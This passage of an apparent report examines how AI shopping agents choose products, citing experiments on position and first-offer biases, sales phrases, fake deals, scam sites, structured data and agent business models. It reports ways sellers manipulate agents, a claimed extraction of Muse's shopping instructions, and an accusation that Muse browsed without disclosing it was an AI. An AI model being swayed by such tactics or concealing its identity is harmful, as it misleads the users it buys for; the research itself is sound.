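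Shared information is probably not the whole explanation. The start-up Product.ai put 220 shopping questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, and found repeatable factual conflicts in the answers to 86% of them, according to The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026). The services often disagreed about prices and specifications. Product.ai sells checks on product claims, and it tested chatbots rather than Andreessen Horowitz's four agents, but its results suggest that AI services don't all work from the same facts.

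Moore and Moore leave out several details that readers would need to judge their percentages:

- They don't explain how they selected the prompts. A test with more products like Canva, which already dominate their category, would produce more agreement.
- They don't report how many times each agent ran each prompt. The totals work out at about nine runs per prompt, or just over two per agent if they spread the runs evenly. Product.ai, by comparison, asked each service every question five times.
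- They don't show how often an agent agreed with itself. If Muse repeats its own pick only 75% of the time, a 73% match with other agents is remarkable. If it repeats itself 99% of the time, the match is less striking.
- They give no error margins. For 72% of 275 independent comparisons, the margin would be about five percentage points either way. Repeated runs of the same prompt aren't fully independent, so the real margin is probably wider.
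- They don't say whether they varied the order of the options. If the Shark always came first in the prompt, that may have helped it.
- They don't say what the agents had in memory about the test users, although they found that agents check their memory first.

The tests also include no comparison with people. Four people asked to recommend a good hairdryer might agree fairly often too, especially if they all read the same magazine.

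### Eight products on a page

Showing different models the same products and facts can separate their preferences from the information they have. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They built a mock online shop with real Amazon listings from eight categories, including toothpaste, staplers and washing machines. Each model saw a page with two rows of four products and had to buy one that would suit a typical person.

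For each category, Allouah and colleagues created 500 versions of the page. They randomized the products' positions, prices, ratings and number of reviews, and which products had labels such as "Sponsored". This let them measure how each factor affected sales.

They estimated the effects with a conditional logit model, which gives every product a score. The chance that an agent picks a product is e raised to that product's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. Any advantage that raises a product's score therefore multiplies its odds of being picked. With Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" label, which a marketplace awards to products it recommends, adds 1.06 to the score and so multiplies the odds by about 2.9. This would raise a product's chance of being picked from 10% (odds of 1 to 9) to about 24% (odds of 2.9 to 9).

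The table shows how several changes would affect a product that starts with a 10% chance. The bottom row follows from the paper's price estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Price 10% lower | 11.6% | 11.6% | 12.3% |

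These results fit the firm's finding that small discounts do little. An extra tenth of a star influenced the models' choices considerably more than a 10% discount. The experiments differ because the firm's discounts came from a less trusted seller, but in both, the price cut was too small to offset much of a disadvantage. The models' overall price sensitivity was broadly similar to what economists have measured in people choosing between brands.

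A "Sponsored" label slightly lowered a product's chances of being chosen. Advertising can still be worthwhile, because it may also buy a better position on the page, which mattered a great deal. A product that Claude Sonnet 4 chose 4.5% of the time in the bottom right corner would be chosen about five times as often in the middle of the top row. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top offset roughly a doubling of its price with Claude and GPT-4.1, but only a 17% increase with Gemini. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the left-hand column, Claude the two middle columns, and Gemini the two on the right.

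The models' product choices differed too. Claude picked one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, and the other two each picked it about 25%. If their choices were independent, all three would have chosen that watch in only about 3% of cases. This is far less agreement than Moore and Moore found, even though these models had identical information. Newer models may choose more similarly, or the agents in the firm's tests may have found the same favourable reviews, which Allouah and colleagues' mock page didn't include.

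Some picks were still highly concentrated. None of the three models ever bought the Amazon Basics or Arrow stapler, so a low price or a famous brand evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will ever choose a product.

Allouah and colleagues found that position still affected the models' choices when a plain list of product data, the form in which an agent might receive products through an API, replaced the page. The models also kept favouring certain positions when instructed to ignore position. An instruction to prioritize price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label, but didn't remove the position effect.

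The 2026 version of the study covers several models and still finds substantial differences between them, according to a summary in *AI-Mediation in Retail Markets* (2026). Some of the plain mistakes that models made in the 2025 version should now be rarer. When products were identical except that one cost 1% less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed the cheaper one more than 63% of the time, while GPT-4.1 missed a slightly lower price only about 9% of the time. But a model could become much better at comparing prices and still prefer products in the left-hand column.

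### The first offer that will do

Allouah and colleagues showed agents all the products at once, while Microsoft researchers studied what happens when offers arrive one after another. Their paper, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), simulated a market in which AI agents represented both the customers and the businesses. In one version, 100 customers could choose from 300 invented Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched for businesses, sent them messages, received proposals and paid for one.

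A typical customer wanted a plate of crispy flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Bansal and colleagues calculated the customer's gain as the meal's value minus its price, and valued a suitable meal at twice the average price. If flautas cost $11 on average, a suitable meal was worth $22, so a customer who bought a $10 plate at the right restaurant gained $12. The same plate at a restaurant without live music was worth nothing to the customer, who lost $10.

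When an agent received several proposals, it accepted the first between 60% and 100% of the time, and in many cases it almost never accepted the third. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first proposal in some conditions. In its least biased result, GPT-4.1 still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13% of the time. A restaurant in such a market might therefore gain more from responding faster than from improving its food.

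Position in the search results had little effect on the leading models in Bansal and colleagues' market, which seems to contradict Allouah and colleagues. The order of options may matter mainly when an agent is choosing among them. The models in Allouah and colleagues' experiment chose directly from the page, whereas in Bansal and colleagues' market the search results only determined which businesses an agent could contact, and the agent chose later, when proposals arrived.

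An ordinary shop doesn't send proposals, so this bias can't apply directly to Ben's headphones. But Muse could have a similar tendency to accept the first suitable pair it finds. If so, a seller could benefit more from being in Meta's catalogue than from offering a slightly better pair.

Narrow search may also have advantages. Most models contacted only a few businesses even when they could see many more, much as Muse opens only a few product pages. When Bansal and colleagues increased the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which probably worsened its results. They suspect that longer lists led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses and accept their early offers. An agent that compares proposals properly could presumably benefit from a longer list,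 so these results are a poor guide to how the best agents of late 2026 would handle one.

### What a sales phrase is worth

Agents chose the better return policy in 86% of equal-price tests, but those tests did not measure how much extra they would pay for it. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) developed a way to measure this in *A Cue's Hidden Price*. They showed a model two matched products and added one sentence to the description of one of them, such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers." They then raised that product's price in steps, up to 26% above the other's. The sentence's "price-equivalent" is the extra cost at which the model chose the product half the time.

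They ran 113,472 trials with headphones and coffee machines. When prices were equal, six of the conditions made a model choose the favoured product at least 95% of the time, so all six looked about equally powerful. Their price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%, or from $2.40 to about $32 on a $150 pair of headphones. An equal-price test like the firm's could easily miss a difference of this size.

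Buecheler and colleagues also retested the tendency to choose whichever option comes first. A simple experiment can hide this tendency. If a model always picks the product on the left, and the improved description appears on the left in half the trials, the model will choose the product with the improved description exactly half the time. This result would show that the description had no effect, but not that the model was choosing by position. The researchers therefore measured the effect of position separately, and excluded one small Llama model from their comparisons because position drove its choices.

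Most of the models in the October 2026 paper are older, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude Sonnet and Haiku. The results confirm that models of that generation favour the first option, but they can't show whether Muse or Dots do.

They also tested Jev, a model that outputs the probability of each choice instead of text. Most sales phrases had little effect on its choices, but the strongest claims of popularity did change them. This is another reason to doubt that any one phrase works on all agents.

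The Microsoft team found that some models resisted sales tactics better than others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by fake awards, invented popularity claims and scare stories about competitors, while GPT-4o was vulnerable to several of them. But those tactics were crude (one advertised 50,000 satisfied customers in capital letters), and a model that ignores them may still respond to a calm, plausible claim.

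### Fake deals and fake shops

The firm found that agents avoided sellers offering more than half off. But in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, Manic (2026) reports that nine AI models bought an obviously fake deal on 37% of 6,156 Christmas shopping trips. Claude Opus never bought it. If each model made the same number of trips, the other eight bought it about 42% of the time on average.

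Both results could be right. The firm's agents had a more trusted seller to compare with the cheap one, which may have made a suspicious price easier to notice. They may also run on better models than some of Manic's nine. An agent that asks for approval gives its user a last chance to catch the mistake, although a user who sees a bargain may not check carefully.

The preference for trusted sellers also helps only if the agent can tell which sellers deserve trust. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company Podqi asked chatbots where to buy 151 brands and whether those brands had regional websites. Risky sites, such as imitations of real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers with a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop and only 9% warned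 the user away.

CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reported just before Black Friday that scammers were using AI to create some of the shops that AI tools were sending people to. Smaller brands were the most likely to lose their place to a scam site. The tools were chatbots answering questions, and an agent that visits the site might notice more. But recognizing the real shop among imitations is harder than choosing between a trusted seller and a cheap one when someone has already supplied both.

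### Model quirks as a market force

Educating Silicon's *Selling to Agents* argues that models' quirks could become an economic force. A model that always buys the product on the left can affect every purchase it makes for millions of people, while one person with the same habit has no noticeable effect on the market. Companies usually leave a model unchanged between releases, so its odd preferences can last long enough for sellers to discover and exploit them. As an example of such a preference, the essay describes how ChatGPT advised adding more em dashes to a blog post and repeated the advice after the writer objected.

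Allouah and colleagues showed that sellers can already exploit models' preferences. They gave an AI model one product's description and its competitors' sales, and asked it to rewrite the description without inventing features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The new description made no statistically significant difference in three quarters of the product-model combinations, but one phone case gained 23.6 points with Gemini. Only one seller changed its description at a time, and some of the gain might disappear if all eight did.

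A seller can also lose such an advantage when an agent's model is updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares in the mock shop shifted substantially, although the products had not changed, and the model began favouring the top row instead of the bottom. In the earlier example of four agents, the favourite headphones would get about 700 of every 1,000 picks and each rival about 60. If an update made a rival the new favourite, the old one could lose more than 90% of its agent sales. Such updates will reach more countries as agents spread. Meta and OpenAI have now launched Muse and Dots in Britain, according to The Media Leader's *Will Muse and Dots change shopping as we know it?* (2026).

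Markets might correct some of agents' tendency to choose the same products. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes a simulated freight market in which AI agents chose carriers while prices, capacity and ratings responded to their choices. The agents' agreement was extreme on the first day, but whether it lasted depended on how the market worked. Similarly, a popular pair of headphones might sell out or become more expensive, and agents would then choose something else.

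Reviews could reinforce agents' default picks. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, a product with twice as many reviews could cost 17% to 37% more, depending on the model, without losing sales. If a default pick collects more reviews because agents keep choosing it, those reviews will make agents more likely to choose it again.

New products could be at a particular disadvantage. Educating Silicon suggests that agents may stick to products from their training data rather than explore new ones. Its evidence is from software, where Claude models of the 4.5 generation favoured older programming tools and the 4.6 generation more often picked newer ones or wrote their own code. The two generations came out only four months apart, so newer training data may not explain the whole change. A shopping agent that searches a catalogue or the web can still find headphones released after its training,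 though new headphones will have few reviews at first.

Andreessen Horowitz also expects agents to suggest the same few products to everyone who asks for something vague, such as a red dress for a party, but notes that Google search already does much the same. Agents might therefore change which dresses sell best without making the market much more concentrated.

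## Whether readable product data and clear prices win sales

Sellers can't stop an agent from favouring the left-hand column, but they can rewrite their own product pages. Moore and Moore advise them to find the uses or customers for which their product beats its rivals, to prove that it does, and to "optimize your product page for agent crawlers, not just human eyeballs". EconoTimes summarises this last point as giving agents information on prices, product features and restrictions.

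The second piece of advice is based on a difference in what chatbots and agents read. Ana's chatbot relies heavily on reviews, press articles and forums, so whether it mentions a brand depends largely on what other people publish. Ben's agent has to find a pair he can order, so it is more likely to open the product page, which the seller controls.

A well-organized product page won't make up for a 3.1-star rating on a pair of headphones. Muse usually searches Meta's catalogue first, so for sales through Muse, the catalogue entry may well matter more than the page.

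### Two pages for the same headphones

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones. Ben wants a noise-cancelling pair for his train commute and will pay up to $150, including delivery but not sales tax.

The first shop's page has a large photograph and the slogan "Silence, reimagined". The price, $139, appears only after a visitor picks a colour and adds the headphones to the cart. Some shops hide prices this way because the manufacturer doesn't let them advertise a discount. A $14 shipping fee at checkout brings the total to $153.

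The second shop charges $142 plus $5 for delivery, or $147 in total. It shows both amounts near the top of the page and repeats them in structured data, in the page's code:

| Fact | Label in the code | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Price | price | 142.00 |
| Currency | priceCurrency | USD |
| Stock | availability | InStock |
| Delivery cost | shippingRate | 5.00 USD |
| Returns | merchantReturnDays | 30 |
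| Rating | ratingValue | 4.6 |

The labels come from Schema.org, a shared vocabulary that the big search engines set up in 2011. Ben's agent might go through the two pages like this:

1. On the second shop's page, it reads the price and delivery cost, adds them up and gets $147. The headphones are in stock and Ben can return them, so they go on the shortlist.
2. On the first shop's page, it finds no price. It may give up here, and the shop loses its chance of a sale.
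3. If it picks a colour and fills the cart, it finds a price of $139, which looks $3 cheaper than the second shop's. An agent that stops here will recommend the wrong shop.
4. If it goes on to checkout and enters Ben's address, it finds the shipping fee. The total is over his limit, so it returns to the second shop.

Hiding the fee can therefore win a hasty agent's recommendation, at least until Ben sees the total he is approving. Hiding the price is riskier, especially for a shop with a good offer, which has the most to gain from clear data. If the first shop had charged $120 plus $14, it would have had the better offer but might still have lost the sale at step 2.

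The labels in the table don't show whether the headphones suit a commuter. The second shop needs to add a few plain sentences saying that they weigh 208 grams, reduce low engine noise more than voices, and aren't waterproof, so they are a poor choice for running. If the agent remembers Ben's commute and the old pair that pinched, it can use the weight and the noise reduction. The warning about running may lose the shop a sale to a jogger, but it may also prevent a return. To prove that the headphones are better than others, the shop would also need evidence such as a measurement or an independent test.

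Some agents may never read the structured data. Perplexity's Comet, for example, works from screenshots, so the price has to be visible on the page, as it does for Ana.

PayPal's *35 tips to optimize your products for AI discovery* also recommends clear, consistent product titles and the same identifying numbers wherever a product appears, such as the GTIN, the number a barcode encodes. If both shops list the GTIN, an agent can tell that they are selling the same headphones and compare their totals.

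### Feeds, catalogues and profiles

A good product page doesn't help if the agent never opens it, so a seller can use a product feed to send the same facts to the agent's maker in advance. The feed usually has a separate entry for each version of a product, since the black headphones may be in stock when the white ones aren't. The seller has to keep the feed current. If a shop changes a price at noon and sends its feed at midnight, agents may use the wrong price for 12 hours.

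Businesses already use Meta's catalogues to advertise and sell on Facebook and Instagram, so a shop that advertises there may already have its products where Muse searches. If 400 pairs of headphones match Ben's request, Muse's limit of 50 options excludes at least 350 before it compares any, and a seller can't easily find out whether its pair was among those excluded.

OpenAI gives sellers a little more information. Businesses in ChatGPT, its beta service from November, includes a tool called Business Hub. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents* that verified companies can use the tool to correct their listings and keep prices and stock levels current. The tool also counts a company's mentions in ChatGPT and the website visits that come from them. It shows the company which topics are common in those conversations, but not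 the conversations themselves. A headphone maker might learn that people often ask about comfort, and add the headphones' weight to its page.

Uploading a feed doesn't guarantee a place in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Businesses in ChatGPT* says only that ChatGPT "may use this information to answer customer questions".

Some American companies can also set up a Business Agent, a chatbot that answers customers' questions from the company's own product and policy information. OpenAI's *Introducing Businesses in ChatGPT* says the agent is available at first only to eligible online shops and services. The chat is labelled and separate from ChatGPT's own answers, and the agent must keep prices accurate and avoid pressure tactics. For now, it sends buyers to the company's website. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026) connects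 the service to the end of Instant Checkout. OpenAI has no checkout of its own to offer these businesses, so it is asking them for better data.

The newsletter Growth Unhinged quotes Stripe's main lesson from six months of its commerce protocol with OpenAI: "ingestion-ready" product data determines whether a seller shows up reliably. A seller has to show up to make a sale, but all its competitors may show up too.

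Software can automate part of the work of making a store usable by agents. Hunt (2026), in *Your Store Is 'Agent-Ready' By Default, We Tested 122 Shopify Stores*, found that agents could build a checkout at leading Shopify stores but couldn't answer basic questions about delivery or cancellation. Shopify can build the same checkout for every merchant, but only the merchant knows when an order will arrive.

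Agents can also miss product information that a shop has in its catalogue, and Adobe sells a tool to address this. According to Adobe's *Enrich Product Detail Pages*, agents don't search pages deeply, so they miss details such as sizes, technical specifications and compatibility. The tool adds these details to the version of the page served to AI visitors. Shoppers don't see the addition, according to MediaPost's *Bots And Brains For Brands Are Fed By AI-Readable Data* (2026).

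The tool targets only visitors that identify themselves as AI. An agent that browses without disclosing that it is one, as Amazon accused Muse of doing, would presumably get the ordinary page. A shop that wants to reach those agents has to put the information on that page too.

### Growth stories from merchants

Shopify has published results from individual merchants, including the cup maker Stanley 1913, the cosmetics brand ILIA, and Cottonique, which makes clothing for people with fabric allergies. These results are before-and-after comparisons, and AI shopping grew so fast in 2026 that almost any merchant could have reported improvement.

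EconoTimes' *Shopify AI Search Orders Reach Nearly 13 Times Year-Earlier Level* (2026) reported that orders from AI searches across Shopify's platform rose nearly 13-fold in the first quarter. If a merchant's AI orders grew tenfold over the same period after it rewrote its product pages, they would still have grown more slowly than those of the platform as a whole.

The benchmark for AI-driven growth also changed during the year. In August, *Shopify says AI tools are driving sales, not replacing search engines* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that AI-driven traffic and orders had tripled. *Shopify Says AI Shopping Agents Are Selling 3.3x More* (Ehsan, 2026) reported that Shopify's AI sales on Black Friday were 3.3 times the previous year's, but noted that nobody had given a dollar figure for them. A merchant's tenfold growth would be well above average by these later measures, but it means little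 without the dates and a comparison with similar shops.

The three brands also differ in ways unrelated to their data. Stanley's cups were famous before shopping agents existed, and many people ask for them by name. Cottonique is closer to what Moore and Moore have in mind, because someone allergic to elastic has few brands to choose from and a strong reason to ask an AI for help. But a brand like that could gain from the spread of chatbots even if it never changed its website.

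Shopify has also found that visits from AI convert at twice the rate of visits from unpaid search results when people are buying things that need research, though search still brings more traffic (*AI and organic search are doing different jobs*, 2026). The higher conversion rate is a good reason to want AI recommendations, but it isn't evidence that readable data produces them.

In a YouGov survey for Stripe, 76% of 155 senior e-commerce managers in Australia said that visitors from AI converted at a significantly higher rate, according to Dynamic Business' *How to get AI tools recommending your products before Black Friday*. Some may have measured this carefully, but the survey doesn't settle the question either, because it didn't test how changing a page affects sales.

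### What experiments have tested

The Shark and Dyson tests support the advice about specific uses only indirectly, because Moore and Moore changed the shopper's request and left the hairdryers' pages alone. They also changed only the request in their software test, where Adobe's design tools made the top list much more often once the user mentioned team templates. Agents clearly respond to a particular need, but the tests didn't measure whether Dyson would win more sales by writing "for fine hair" at the top of its page. The agents found the relevant features without that phrase.

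Allouah and colleagues used AI to rewrite product descriptions. The new descriptions raised a product's market share by a few percentage points on average, though most of the individual changes had no clear effect. This is evidence that wording can affect sales to agents. But the agents could already read the original descriptions, so the experiment tested persuasion more than readability. It also simplified shopping, since the agent couldn't go back and forth between products.

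Research on GEO usually measures visibility instead of sales. *GEO*, a 2023 paper by Aggarwal and colleagues, introduced the term and found that changes such as adding quotations and statistics could raise a page's visibility in AI answers by up to 40%. Visibility may be most of what a news site wants, but a headphone maker can appear in more answers and still lose sales to cheaper competitors.

The result of the best-known experiment on clear prices counts against the idea that they win sales. In 2015 the ticket site StubHub showed some randomly chosen users the full price from the start and showed others the fees only at checkout. Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2021) reported in *Price Salience and Product Choice* that the users who saw the fees late spent about 21% more and were 14% more likely to buy.

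If that result applied to a shop that hides its fees and takes 50,000 orders a year, the shop would lose about 6,000 orders from people by showing the fees from the start, far more than the eight or so it gets from agents. The effect would probably be smaller, because ticket fees are large and a fan who wants one particular concert has few other places to buy a ticket, while Ben can buy his headphones almost anywhere. Still, a change that helps with agents may not help with other customers.

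A direct test of readable data would be simple to design. A shop would add structured data to a random half of its listings and compare their orders with those of the other half. It would also have to check that the improved listings weren't just taking sales from its other products.

The small number of agent orders makes this test difficult. If better data raised them by 20%, a shop would need about 950 agent orders across the two groups for an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Because only one order in 6,150 comes from an agent, the shop would need nearly six million orders in total. Very few shops are that large, but Shopify could run the test across many merchants at once. Ordinary merchants could more easily run a similar test on AI referrals, which are far more common.

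### What price law requires

Laws in some markets limit how far sellers can hide fees to win sales from people. The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on unfair or deceptive fees took effect in May 2025 and covers live-event tickets and short-term lodging. The advertised price must include all mandatory fees, and the seller must display it more prominently than other prices. A hotel can't advertise a room at $120 and add a mandatory $30 resort fee at checkout.

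The rule matters for agents because travel was the largest share of their spending in YipitData's figures, and some of that money goes to hotels. An agent with a limit of $150 a night can rely on the advertised price more than before, although the seller may still leave out taxes.

The federal rule doesn't cover headphones. A broader California law, in effect since July 2024, bans advertised prices that leave out mandatory fees for most consumer goods and services. But it lets sellers add the actual cost of shipping later, so the first shop's $14 could be legal even there. Neither law requires structured data. For most physical goods, Moore and Moore therefore recommend more than American law requires.

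### If every seller follows the advice

The advantage from readable data should shrink as competitors copy it. If all the shops selling Ben's headphones publish complete data, none of them will stand out for it. But a shop that leaves its data incomplete while the others fix theirs would still be at a disadvantage.

Xero, an accounting software company, found that 54% of Australian small businesses had taken no practical steps to prepare for AI shopping agents, according to Dynamic Business' *How to get your store ready for AI shopping agents*, published in late November. Shops on a platform like Shopify may have less time to get ahead of competitors, because the platform can upgrade all of its shops at once.

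The advice about specific uses should work better. One pair of headphones can be the best for commuters, another for runners and a third for people with small heads, and all three makers can gain if agents match them with the right customers. But only one pair can be the best for commuters, and a maker whose headphones have no real strength has no advantage to demonstrate.

Clear prices could also make competition harsher. Once an agent can add up every shop's price and delivery fee, a shop that charges $147 could lose sales to one that charges $143. A more trusted shop has some protection, since discounts below 10% didn't draw agents away from such sellers in the tests. But two equally trusted shops selling the same headphones differ in little besides price, delivery and returns. Retailers that sell other companies' brands are therefore more exposed to price competition than makers of unusual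 products. Buyers gain either way, so governments have a good reason to favor clear prices even when shops oppose them.

### Text that misleads agents

Safahi (2026), in *Selling to Someone Who Cannot Be Charmed*, expects agents to reward honest sellers. A countdown timer or a flattering photograph doesn't sway an agent, which "can only be informed". Safahi thinks that sellers will have to compete on accuracy, completeness, consistency and plain terms, and that an agent will rank a product lower if its weight or return period is missing.

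The experiments only partly support this. Buecheler and colleagues found that an agent may ignore the photograph and still pay more for a product described as popular, and some of the models in Manic's test fell for an obviously fake deal. Safahi also writes that an agent accepts the fields on a page as true. If so, a dishonest seller could benefit from filling in all of them.

Content that only agents see makes this harder to catch. Adobe's tool draws on the shop's real catalogue, and most shops presumably use it honestly. But if the agent's version of a page described the headphones as waterproof and the public version didn't, Ben couldn't easily find out why his agent chose them. Search engines have faced this problem for years and penalize sites that show crawlers different content to improve their rankings. Agent makers could similarly compare the structured data, the feed and the visible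 page, and distrust sellers whose versions conflict.

That check wouldn't catch a seller who tells the same lie everywhere. Safahi answers that agents will pool data on what happens after purchases, so a bag that doesn't fit the laptop it was sold for will soon get a bad record. This could work well, but the agent's maker would need to know that the buyer was disappointed. If Ben returns his headphones by post, Meta may not find out why, even though the shop does.

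## Whom the agent serves and who gets paid

Ben's agent could choose the wrong headphones because of a seller's false claims or because of the interests of the company that runs it. His agent, Muse, belongs to Meta, which plans to collect money from shops. Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, compares such an agent to a butler whose loyalty "will follow the coin". Azhar prefers to book flights directly with the airline and wonders what will happen to that preference now that Meta has a deal with Expedia.

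### Four ways to pay for an agent

The user can pay. Muse is free up to a generous weekly limit, and heavier users can subscribe for $20 or $100 a month, according to UncoverAlpha (2026), in *Meta just launched its most important product since WhatsApp and Instagram*. OpenAI has opened Dots only to subscribers on its Plus plan or a more expensive one. Subscribers who feel badly served can cancel, which gives the company a reason to find them the right headphones. But every page an agent reads costs money to process, so a company that charges a flat fee also has a reason to end the search early.

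Sellers can pay a share of each sale. When Muse launched, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta would eventually "take a very small cut of whatever the transaction is", potentially from the businesses (Sources, *Mark Zuckerberg on Muse, Meta's biggest AI bet yet*). In October he told investors that he expected businesses to pay. He also said that Meta would start making money from Muse "somewhat sooner" than it usually does with new products, which Sunny K S's *Meta's Muse AI* links to the cost of computing. As of 1 October, Meta had not disclosed the size of the fee (MBI Deep Dives, 2026, *Why Muse May Never Need Ads*).

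A cut gives Meta a reason to make Muse good at finishing purchases. It also means Meta earns nothing if Muse advises Ben to keep his old headphones, and earns slightly more if he buys an expensive pair than a cheap one.

Advertisers can fund an agent. Meta's personal AI agent, Muse, launched without ads, and Meta promises not to share users' conversations with its advertising systems. The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent* points out that Meta could withdraw this promise. Meta has also announced an encrypted version of Muse, whose conversations even Meta's staff couldn't read, which would offer firmer protection.

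OpenAI has sold ads in ChatGPT since 9 February 2026, starting with Americans on its Free and Go plans, according to the technology company Ivinco. OpenAI says the ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers. If that's true, an ad beside the answer is no worse for Ana than one beside a search result. Ads would be more worrying in an agent that shows Ben a single pair and asks him to approve it, because he would have no unpaid results to compare it with.

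An agent's maker can also favour its own catalogue. *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Muse usually searches Meta's catalogue first, and that shoppers can check out inside the chat only for products in that catalogue. This gives sellers a reason to join the catalogue and perhaps, later, to pay for a better place in it.

The evidence so far doesn't suggest that Muse simply promotes the catalogue's products. Profound, a company that tracks how AI agents treat brands, ran 50 prompts from one retail category through a single Muse account. In a typical case, the catalogue supplied about 95% of the candidate products but only two of the six that Muse showed.

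Profound also says it extracted Muse's shopping instructions in September. The instructions were for Muse to save the shopper money, discard products priced far outside the normal range, and fill its top five places with well-known merchants. Meta may have changed them since. A preference for well-known shops protects Ben from some scams but hurts new shops, even though nobody has paid for it.

MBI Deep Dives argues convincingly that a general agent can still be more neutral than a seller's own agent. DoorDash's agent won't tell a customer that the same burrito bowl is cheaper on Uber Eats, whereas a user can tell Muse to always check for a lower price. Whether Muse stays neutral once sellers are paying Meta depends a great deal on how they pay.

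### One order under different arrangements

Suppose two shops sell the same headphones on the same terms, one for $218 (the average order placed by an agent on Forter's network) and the other for $208. Ben would want the cheaper pair. The table shows what the agent's maker would earn from each sale under four invented arrangements.

| Arrangement | Sale at $218 | Sale at $208 | Gain from choosing the $218 shop |
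|---|---|---|---|
| Ben pays a subscription | No extra | No extra | None |
| Both shops pay a 2% cut | $4.36 | $4.16 | $0.20 |
| Only the $218 shop pays the 2% cut | $4.36 | Nothing | $4.36 |
| The $218 shop pays $15 per sale for first place | $15.00 | Nothing | $15.00 |

With a uniform cut, Meta would gain 20 cents by costing Ben $10, which is hardly worth the risk of losing his trust. It would gain about 20 times as much if only one of the shops paid, and 75 times as much with paid placement. So a small fee does little harm if every seller pays the same rate. Azhar's Expedia example is more troubling because a traveller could book with an airline that has no deal with Meta.

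The shop also has to cover its $15 fee. Immerman and Rodriguez note that customers accept higher menu prices on DoorDash, which restaurants needed to afford the app's charges. If shops raise prices to cover agents' fees, Ben will pay for his free agent through those higher prices, and people who don't use an agent may pay more too.

A 2% fee on orders could probably cover the cost of running an agent for someone who shops with it regularly. UncoverAlpha's rough scenario assumes that an average user consumes 5 to 10 million tokens (small pieces of text that a model processes) a week, at a cost to Meta of 10 to 20 cents per million. That comes to between $26 and $104 a year, or the fees on 6 to 24 orders of $218. This estimate leaves out the cost of the virtual machines, and many people will use Muse mostly for email, which brings in no fees.

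Zuckerberg wants Muse to do much more than cover its costs. *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Meta's apps earn several hundred dollars a year from each American user and that he expects Muse to earn more. At a 2% cut, a user would have to place about 69 orders a year, at $218 each, for Meta to earn even $300. Meta could reach its target with subscriptions, a higher cut or a lot of travel booking, but it could also be tempted to sell placement.

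The current sums are tiny compared with Meta's advertising revenue. Agent orders paid through Stripe's Link peaked over the holidays at an annual rate of about $1 billion. If Muse had placed all of them at that rate, a 2% cut would have brought Meta $20 million a year. Meta's advertising earned that much about every 42 minutes in the third quarter, when it brought in $63.1 billion.

### When honest advice still misleads

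An assistant with no stake in the sale can also leave its user worse off. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) models a market with three products, of high, middle and low quality. A platform sells two, and the third is available elsewhere. Shoppers give too much weight to price or quality, depending on which difference stands out. An AI assistant then shows each shopper the two products that are truly best for her and lets her choose.

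Say Ana would have bought headphones for $150 that were worth $200 to her, a gain of $50. The assistant recommends the same pair, which competition has cut to $145, but also shows her a $110 pair that is worth $140 to her. The price difference draws her attention, so she buys the cheaper pair and gains only $30. She pays $40 less than the original $150, but the headphones she gets are worth $60 less to her.

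An agent that chose for Ana would avoid this mistake. But Guo and colleagues found that the AI design the platform prefers can leave both the platform and shoppers as a group worse off than the best arrangement without AI, because sellers change their prices in response. The result is theoretical and assumes that sellers correctly anticipate how the AI chooses, so it doesn't establish how often this happens.

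### Taking a marketplace's profits without a warehouse

Immerman and Rodriguez argue that assistants could take much of a marketplace's profit while leaving it with the hard work of delivering orders and fixing what goes wrong. Marketplaces such as Amazon and DoorDash won their customers by doing that work reliably, then earned money from those customers' attention through advertising and commissions. If people decide what to buy in an assistant instead, the marketplace may still deliver the order but lose the chance to show sponsored products first.

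Amazon had $69 billion of advertising revenue in 2025 and $34 billion of operating income outside its cloud computing business. Immerman and Rodriguez assume Amazon kept 70% of the advertising revenue after direct costs. That is about $48 billion, so the rest of the non-cloud business would have lost about $14 billion. The 70% is a guess, but advertising would account for all the operating income at any margin above 49%.

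They think a company's response to agents should depend on how many new customers agents can bring and how much of its profit comes from controlling what people see. DoorDash would welcome an agent that brings it a new diner, even on poor terms, but an agent that captures an order DoorDash would have received anyway makes that order less profitable. Domino's faced the same choice with delivery apps. It stayed off them for years to keep its customer relationships, then joined to reach new customers but limited its loyalty programme to its own ordering platforms.

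In their example of the assistant that orders dinner, DoorDash would earn something for the delivery but no marketplace commission.

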